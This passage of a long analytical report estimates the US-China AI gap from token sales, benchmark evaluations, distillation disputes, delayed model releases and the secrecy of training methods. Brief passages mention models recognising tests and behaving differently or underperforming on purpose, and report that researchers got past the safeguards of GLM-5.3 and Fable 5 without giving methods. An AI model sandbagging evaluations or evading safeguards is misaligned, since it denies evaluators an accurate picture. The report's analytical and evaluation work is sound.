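| $0.10 | 11.0 trillion | 27.4 trillion |
| $0.20 | 5.5 trillion | 13.7 trillion |
| $0.40 | 2.7 trillion | 6.8 trillion |
| $1.00 | 1.1 trillion | 2.7 trillion |

For a given revenue, halving the price per token doubles the estimated number of tokens sold. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro to a quarter of its previous level in the spring of 2026, so an analyst who kept using the old price would have estimated only a quarter of the tokens actually sold.

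Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put DeepSeek's paid volume at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. That range includes the central estimate of 5.5 trillion but doesn't confirm it, because they also worked from estimated revenue and published prices. With revenue of $400 million, their range implies an average price of $0.11 to $0.37 per million tokens. At the same prices, Epoch's later revenue figure of $1 billion would imply 7.5 to 25 trillion tokens a day.

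ByteDance provides a better test, because outsiders have figures for both its revenue and its tokens. It earned about $221 million from selling model access in 2025, according to 张. At $0.20 per million tokens, that revenue would correspond to 3 trillion tokens a day. Caixin Global reported that Doubao was handling more than 50 trillion a day that December. Usage grew quickly, so the average for the year was lower, but growth alone is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference. Most of the tokens probably came from free chats and ByteDance's own apps, or were sold for far less than $0.20 per million. The method is best for estimating how much a company sells, and can badly underestimate how much its models are used.

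### Do low prices show efficiency?

Most leading Chinese models complete a typical task for $0.04 to $0.50, compared with $2 to $4 for Anthropic's top models, according to Rhodium's figures in 鞭牛士. If Chinese developers can run good models that cheaply, they need fewer chips than their rivals, and a chip count would underestimate what they can do. TechNode (2026) gives several reasons to think they can. Some Chinese models use 10% or less of their parameters for each task, compared with an estimated 15% to 30% for some American ones. Leading Chinese providers keep their chips more than 70% busy, compared with 40% to 50% for the industry, and pay less for electricity.

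Profit margins explain some of the difference in price. Rhodium estimated gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, at about 65% for Anthropic and 26% for Zhipu. If Zhipu charged $0.25 for a task and Anthropic charged $2.50, those margins would put the cost of the task at about $0.19 for Zhipu and $0.88 for Anthropic. The tenfold difference in price would then reflect a less than fivefold difference in cost. Smaller models doing less demanding work explain some of the remaining difference.

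DeepSeek is a stronger case for efficiency. Epoch estimated its gross margin on V4 access at 70% to 80%, which is hard to reconcile with selling below cost. Rhodium's estimate for the whole company was lower, about 45%. MiniMax's consumer apps had a gross margin of only 4.7% in the first nine months of 2025, so their low prices are better evidence of competition for users than of efficiency.

The costs themselves could still include a hidden subsidy, for example if a state-backed data centre rents out chips too cheaply. State funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026 and 47% of the investment in chips and servers. Gross margins also exclude research spending. Before listing, Zhipu and MiniMax each lost more than $10 for every dollar of revenue, and investors covered the losses.

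Spare capacity is another possible explanation, since the owner of an idle chip gains from any price above the cost of electricity. China's industry ministry reported that computing facilities were 71.4% utilised at the end of June 2026, so spare capacity may play some part. But the leading developers complain of too few chips, and some have recently raised prices, so a general glut is unlikely. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Wire China that agents can raise the infrastructure cost per user by 10 to 100 times, which makes cheap flat-rate services hard to sustain.

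The most useful evidence comes from companies that run somebody else's model. Eight of the 26 firms competing with Zhipu to sell GLM 5.3 Flash charged less than Zhipu did. They had little reason to sell at a loss to promote another company's model, although some may have done so to gain market share. When many independent sellers keep a low price for months, the model is probably cheap to run. This doesn't show that it was cheap to train, or that its developer could build a better one.

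### A project run by the state

If a government built a frontier model for its own use, analysts would have no revenue, fundraising, listing documents, prices or OpenRouter shares to study, and the capital spending could be hidden in a secret budget. A private laboratory working for the state would be easier to follow because it would still have financial accounts. Zhipu's accounts, for example, show that custom installations on clients' own machines, many of them for government agencies, state companies and banks, fell from 73.7% of revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. A sudden rise in that share would be worth investigating.

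Some commercial evidence would remain because the state would have to get its chips from somewhere. Chipmakers that sold to the project might still report the revenue, though without naming the buyer. If the government took 500,000 of the roughly 1.8 million H100e in China, chip rental prices would jump, companies would spend less than they had planned, and commercial token volumes would stop growing. A project that took 50,000, less than 3% of the total, would probably have no visible effect on any of these.

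## What do released models show, and what can be held back?

A company's claims are weak evidence of what its model can do, but analysts can test any model it has released. If the model is available only through a website or programming interface, the questions go to the developer's servers, where the developer could see them and could change the model between tests. If a rival publishes the model's weights, a government can prevent both by running the model on its own machines.

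### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

On 17 September 2026 CAISI published an assessment of the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. A more alarming Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model was strong at building complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help, as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its findings are consistent with CAISI's.

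Two months earlier, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One gave the model 41 known flaws to exploit in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average. The other simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

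CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in five fields.

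| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
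| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. CAISI's earlier evaluations are less useful for estimating the time lag. CAISI (2025) rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. Another evaluation found that DeepSeek's models at the time cost more and performed worse than American ones. V4 Pro, by contrast, was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

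### From test scores to months

To combine such different tests, CAISI uses a version of item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students and exam questions on one scale. It treats each model as a student with a single level of ability, and each task as a question with a single level of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

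The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar method, but also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. To turn ECI scores into a lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. No American model had beaten that score by more than a point until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag was therefore five months when Kimi K2.6 was released. It would then have grown by a day every day until a better Chinese model appeared. Partly for this reason, the lag varied between 4 and 14 months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It averaged seven months over that period.

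An analyst can also convert the gap in points into months of progress. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, about 7.8 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 7.8 points is almost seven months of progress. The two methods give different results because the best score rises in jumps. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, although the average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress at the usual pace.

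The scores are uncertain. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equivalent to about nine months of progress. Some of that uncertainty affects every model in the same way and cancels out in a comparison, but a difference of one or two months between two estimates of the lag still means little.

### Why one gap is seven months and another is 3%

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind US models, down from 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg may have used LiveBench, a public ranking that The Next Web mentions in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, its report on the June figure.

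The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro's average score is 2% below GPT-5.5's on the three mathematics tests, 46% below on the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests, and 17% below across all nine. An index with many easy tests will show a small gap because both models are close to full marks. For example, a difference in ability that makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task 12.5 times V4 Pro's would raise the chance of success from 50% to 93% on a hard task, but only from 97% to 99.8% on an easy one.

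A gap in months measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. It can stay the same while the percentage gap in test scores shrinks, because both countries' models are approaching the top of the same tests. It also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Eight ECI points are about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, but less than three and a half months at twice that rate. A percentage gap in ECI scores would be meaningless because the scale has no natural zero.

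Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier varied especially widely. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That index gives 58% of its weight to AI agents and short coding problems. An unofficial ECI score of 155.5 put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Both estimates are backward-looking. scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match the overall ability of Mythos Preview. A policymaker who wants to know how long an American advantage will last needs this kind of forecast, which is much less certain.

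Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3's launch, suggested that a US lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, estimated the gap at three to five months. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

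In the better measurements from 2026, the lag in overall ability is four to eight months. With the release of GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview, the lag in hacking could be at the low end of that range.

### Tuned models and weak tests

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests the gap was eight months. A developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well, or train the model on questions much like those in public tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and V4 Pro did badly on the two that use unpublished questions.

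Kimi K3 drew the same suspicion. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes critics who accused Chinese developers of "benchmaxxing", or training models to score well on standard tests even if that makes them less useful in general. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" between the model and its leading American rivals.

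The Decoder suspected CAISI of a political agenda because CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while an independent index showed a roughly constant one. Outsiders can repeat CAISI's public tests but not PortBench, so they can't check some of the least favourable results for V4 Pro. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind, compared with eight for V4 Pro, which is some evidence that it doesn't adjust its results to please Washington.

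Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't draw out its full ability. A model may need particular software around it, more time to reason or several attempts, and its developer usually knows best how to set it up. The British and American testers could run only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or its developer may have trained it to underperform.

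Results also depend on the computing budget. CAISI limited each model to the equivalent of 1 million tokens on each PortBench or hacking task and 100 million on the network attack. Kimi K3 completed that attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The American models are far better in a single attempt, but the difference would matter less to an attacker with a large budget. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

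### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese developers routinely test American models to see how their own compare. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. The benchmarks included no hacking tests and no serious mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Moonshot left out.

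Chinese experts generally estimate a smaller gap than American experts do. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and about two to three months behind afterwards. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a state research academy for information technology, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese. Neither described a test that others could repeat.

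Chinese testers also have worse access. CAISI can run Chinese weights privately, and American developers let it test their own models with the safeguards switched off. A tester in Beijing has to send questions to an American company's servers, where the public version refuses many requests for help with hacking, so the tester would probably underestimate what the American government can do with the same model. Mythos Preview was never open to the public, so China could learn about it only from Anthropic's publications, leaks or spying.

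### The dispute over distillation

American officials say that Chinese developers have copied abilities from American models on a large scale. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts that collected the models' answers, and says some American firms help supply training data. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such campaigns to Chinese laboratories. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs.

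The companies' account records can show who asked the questions and how many they asked, but not how much the resulting model improved. Outsiders can't inspect these records.

DeepSeek gave its most specific public reply in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that its base model was trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that the company had not deliberately added such answers. The statement covers only the models of that period, and outsiders can't check it without the training data.

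The evidence is mixed on how much Moonshot relied on distillation, or training on another model's answers, to build Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the model's poor results in hacking. This is plausible because American models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave few good answers to learn from. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. It could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but probably not for most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Older American models could have contributed more.

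GLM-5.3 is harder to explain as a copy because, when Zhipu announced it in August, only selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse. Distillation from Fable 5 is still possible, since Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards.

Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, which scaling01 considered a possible sign of large-scale distillation. But followers may also improve faster because they know which approaches worked for the leader, or because the tests are easy to train for.

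Whether a developer built a model's abilities itself or copied them from another model matters a great deal for forecasts, though it hardly matters to a government worried about the next cyberattack. If copying saved Chinese developers three months, a measured lag of five months would mean they were about eight months behind in what they could build alone. A developer that depends on copying also can't get far ahead of the models it copies. If American companies block distillation, analysts can see whether the lag grows, but tighter chip controls that came into force at about the same time will make the cause hard to identify.

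### How long developers hold models back

Public tests cover only what developers have chosen to release. A few cases show how long a model can exist before then.

| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training, August 2022 | Public, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | Announced, 20 December 2024 | Public, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Mythos Preview | Available to staff, 24 February 2026 | Selected users, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
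| GLM-5.3 | Announced, 14 August 2026 | Weights, about two weeks later | About 14 days |

The starting points differ. The date for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's account and marks the end of the model's main training, before months of safety work. OpenAI must have had o3 for some time before announcing it. Anthropic's staff may have had an earlier version of Mythos Preview in February than the one announced in April, as scaling01 notes. The fourteen days for GLM-5.3 are only the time Zhipu took to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). How long Zhipu's staff had been using the model is not publicly known.

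Mythos Preview is the clearest case of deliberate restriction. Anthropic judged its hacking skills too dangerous for general release and gave it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, 105 days after its staff gained access to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, according to scaling01. Fortune reported that the American government then temporarily imposed export controls on both models, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

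Zhipu matched much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability within months with GLM-5.3 and published the model's weights. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their tests. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of only about five months.

For recent American models, these cases suggest a delay of between six weeks and four months. The evidence for Chinese models is too thin for a similar estimate. The effect on the comparison is simple:

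gap between internal models = gap between released models + American delay − Chinese delay.

If released Chinese models are five months behind American ones, the gap between the two countries' internal models depends on how long developers in each country wait to release a model. The internal gap is seven months if American developers wait three months and Chinese developers wait one, but two and a half months if American developers wait six weeks and Chinese developers wait four months.

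### Traces of a model in internal use

A laboratory that uses an unreleased model for its own work needs chips to run it. If 1,000 researchers each used a billion tokens a day through AI agents, the total of a trillion tokens a day would take roughly 3,300 to 5,200 Huawei chips at the rates that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips the laboratory had, and how many were serving customers, might notice the extra use. But to an outsider, the same load could be a training experiment or a free service for the parent company's apps.

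Hiring is just as ambiguous. A laboratory might stop recruiting junior programmers because its model can do their work or because it is running out of money. Advertisements for people to manage large numbers of AI agents would be better evidence, though many companies now use agents built on somebody else's model.

A strong internal model could also lead a laboratory to publish a sudden run of good research papers, or to suddenly stop publishing if it no longer wanted to reveal its results. Either change could instead result from a new publication policy or the departure of a few productive people.

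Released products may be a better clue. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so a surprisingly good small model suggests that a larger one exists. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the release behind Bloomberg's 3% figure, might be such a case. But the larger model could equally be V4 Pro or an American model, and better training data alone might explain Flash's performance.

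Leaks can give direct answers, such as a test score or the name of an unreleased model. But a company raising money has reason to leak good news, and employees may have incomplete information. A leak is more convincing if it gives details that analysts can later check, such as a release date or the number of parameters.

### Could China have a large hidden lead?

Past surprises are one reason to take a hidden lead seriously. Fortune reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Kimi K3 fell short of Fable on later tests, but it came closer than many had predicted. The documented delays show that a laboratory can use a model for months before outsiders can test it. A state that feared an American reaction might order a laboratory to keep its best model secret for much longer.

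Limits on computing power do not rule out a secret model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. 50,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed could do that in about four and a half days. A secret project of that size would hardly show up in market data. The failed experiments before a successful run would take much more computing, but a state could spread them over many months.

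China would find it much harder to hide a lead over the United States than to hide a good model. If China's released models are five months behind America's, and American developers hold theirs back for three months, a Chinese laboratory would have to keep a model secret for eight months to draw level and fourteen to lead by six. It would need a much better unpublished method, and could not have relied mainly on copying American models. Building a much larger model would not be enough. Epoch speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would keep the same 50,000 chips busy for more than a year.

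Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release their best models. They are competing for customers and investors, and a company with a world-leading model would lose a great deal by selling an inferior one for a year. It could train its public models on the secret model's outputs, but the public models would then improve unusually fast, whereas Kimi K3's unofficial ECI score was close to the existing Chinese trend. A military project would not face the same commercial pressure, but it would need many of the same researchers and chips.

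A large hidden Chinese lead is therefore unlikely, but a hidden difference of two or three months in either direction is quite plausible. Foreign testers could soon have less evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, outsiders would be comparing new American models with older Chinese ones, and could mistake the restriction for a slowdown in Chinese progress.

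## How long can algorithmic advances be kept secret?

Analysts can count chips and photograph buildings, but a better way of training a model may amount to a few pages of notes and some code. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. With that definition, an analyst can express the value of a secret method in chips:

compute advantage = annual improvement ^ (months of lead ÷ 12).

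If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a laboratory whose methods are a year ahead can match its rival's model with a sixth of the compute, which is equivalent to having six times as many chips. A three-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many chips (6^(1/4)).

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model by a factor of six each year, Chinese developers would need methods about 13 months ahead of American ones to make up the difference. That lead would make up the difference only in training, because methods that reduce the compute needed to train a model don't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it.

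### How fast methods improve

The sixfold rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They estimated how much capability rises with compute alone by comparing models of different sizes within one generation of Meta's Llama, which share methods and data. They then looked at frontier models over time and credited better methods with any improvement that growth in compute did not explain.

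The comparison within generations is the weak point, because Ho and colleagues had only three generations with four models each. For two generations, they estimated that required compute falls four- or fivefold a year, and for Llama 3.1 they estimated twentyfold. Extra compute seemed to add little capability in Llama 3.1, so better methods had to account for more of the progress. The full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

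| Annual improvement | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead | Value of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.4 times the compute | 2.0 | 4 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 9-fold | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 20-fold | 2.1 | 4.5 | 20 |

A government can apply the same reasoning to a rival's released model. If the model is as good as the best domestic one but took a third of the compute, the rival's methods are about seven months ahead at the sixfold rate. But if the compute estimate is off by a factor of two, the result shifts by almost five months, so this calculation can't reliably detect a three-month lead.

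### How methods spread

A developer can publish its methods. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under a licence that lets anyone use them. It usually adds a technical paper. The weights reveal a model's exact architecture but not its training data or most of its training procedure, which the papers describe only partly.

Researchers also take their knowledge of methods with them when they change jobs. Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. A researcher who makes such a move can honour every confidentiality agreement and still know which approaches don't work, which may save the new employer months of failed experiments.

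Products can also hint at algorithmic advances. A model that pauses for a minute before answering is probably using a new method, and a sudden fall in price suggests a cheaper way of running it. Through distillation, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities without learning how the developer produced them. Laboratories that read the same papers and face the same problems also often arrive at the same solution independently.

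Theft is the hardest route to study because victims have reason to keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, but the public didn't learn of it until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The number of known thefts is therefore a poor guide to the total.

### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a valuable method reaching a rival country. They write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two did about equally well in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that 22-point gap is 19 months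 of progress. Epoch AI warns that developers changed several things over the same few months, including how much computing a model spends on each answer, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain.

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. The *Financial Times* later reported that people on the project had to check that colleagues had clearance before discussing it in shared offices. DeepSeek nevertheless put a preview of its own reasoning model online 69 days after o1's. It released R1, with the weights and a paper explaining the method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a comparable model the same day. At the sixfold rate, a lead of 130 days is equivalent to having about 1.9 times the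 compute.

OpenAI was developing the method behind o1 before it released the model. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which Reuters later described as the forerunner of o1. Counting from the first report, OpenAI kept the method from its rivals for about 14 months. Releasing o1 probably shortened the remaining time, because it showed that the approach worked. OpenAI also announced that results improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. If OpenAI had kept o1 for internal use, it would have revealed neither fact.

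Copying a method is also quicker than getting its full benefit. A later entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread, points out that progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that the same reasoning method sped up both companies, but about a year later at Anthropic, though many observers credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help its engineers write code. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so if nostalgebraist is right, the company spent most of a year learning to use a method it already had. An analyst who assumes that a rival's progress speeds up as soon as it copies a method could be wrong by that much.

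The leading laboratories have similarly capable models, which also suggests that big advantages in method don't last long. In late 2025, the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' ranking came from several companies and were all within about four months of progress of each other. This evidence is only indirect, because some of those companies may have made up for worse methods with more chips.

### Nine months of unseen progress at OpenAI

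Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It isolates one stage of development, whereas capability scores reflect everything a developer does to a model. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a Chinese report (虎嗅网, *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported that an unreleased model had reached 0.732 (*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, 2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the unreleased model gave it 48%.

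In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The faster progress had therefore lasted nine months before outsiders could measure it.

At first, public tests showed little sign of the break in OpenAI's loss. The best score in Epoch AI's index rose by 3.5 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the usual pace. METR has since suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, which could explain why the break appears in OpenAI's loss but not in public indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet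 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

Until Pachocki's post, many outsiders thought pretraining had stopped improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the post's figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that it was still improving. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The pessimists had been right about OpenAI's main models for years, and when pretraining did improve, no public measurement showed it at the time.

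Attentive outsiders had some clues. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a new model in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that the company had spent those two years failing to scale up its pretraining. In gw's view, METR should have considered the ordinary explanation that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated research and then used the compute it already had. Someone who took Brockman's remark seriously could have guessed that pretraining was improving again, but not that it was improving seven times as fast.

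There are also reasons to be cautious about the figures. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The test sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Even if the curve is accurate, it reflects both better methods and larger training runs, so it does not show how much of the improvement a rival could match with more chips.

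Loss also doesn't capture much of what happens after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%). A government that tracked only a rival's loss would miss this improvement.

Pachocki acknowledged that publication gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but accepted this to encourage shared safety limits. 虎嗅网 reported the figures to Chinese readers the next day. Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese government thus learned from two company websites what its intelligence services might otherwise have had to steal.

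The US government could use the same measurement on published Chinese models. OpenAI could run the models on its private sample of code, convert loss per token into loss per character so that different ways of splitting text into tokens don't distort the comparison, and then place the models on its own curve.

### Small experiments, many researchers

Those who expect algorithmic secrets to last point out that developing a new algorithm takes little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform that many operations in five days. They would draw about 8 kilowatts, while satellite searches for data centres become reliable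 at around 10 megawatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

A small experiment does not settle whether an idea matters, though. Many ideas that work well on small models work poorly on large ones, and some of the most important advances bring their full benefit only at scale. A laboratory that wants to be sure has to run larger experiments, which take more chips and usually more people. That makes them easier to detect, although outsiders who notice one may still not know what it is testing.

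Algorithmic advances may be hard to keep secret because of the people who work on them. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI worldwide. Many of them know one another, and they keep records of their ideas and experiments because research is difficult otherwise. A spy or a disgruntled colleague can copy those records in minutes.

Suppose that each person who knows a method has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. With 1,000 people, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. With 30 people, the chance is 3%. Suppose also that rivals have a 50% chance of discovering the method themselves within the year. The chance that it stays secret is then 18% with 1,000 people and 49% with 30. Sharing the method with fewer people greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't reduce the chance that a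 rival discovers the method independently.

The evidence suggests that important methods leak or that rivals rediscover them, at least once a product has shown that they work. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Advances that never reach the public may stay secret for longer, and they are less likely to appear in any list of cases, so the known intervals probably underestimate how long secrets last in general.

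### Fewer people who know

Laboratories have been publishing less for several years. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, architecture, data or training method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. At the sixfold rate, a rival who depended on those papers would need 2.4 times the compute to keep up. The personal essay *OpenAI Is Losing & Will Continue to Lose* contrasts OpenAI's silence about its methods with DeepSeek's papers. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing, American analysts can study Chinese methods more easily than Chinese analysts can study American ones.

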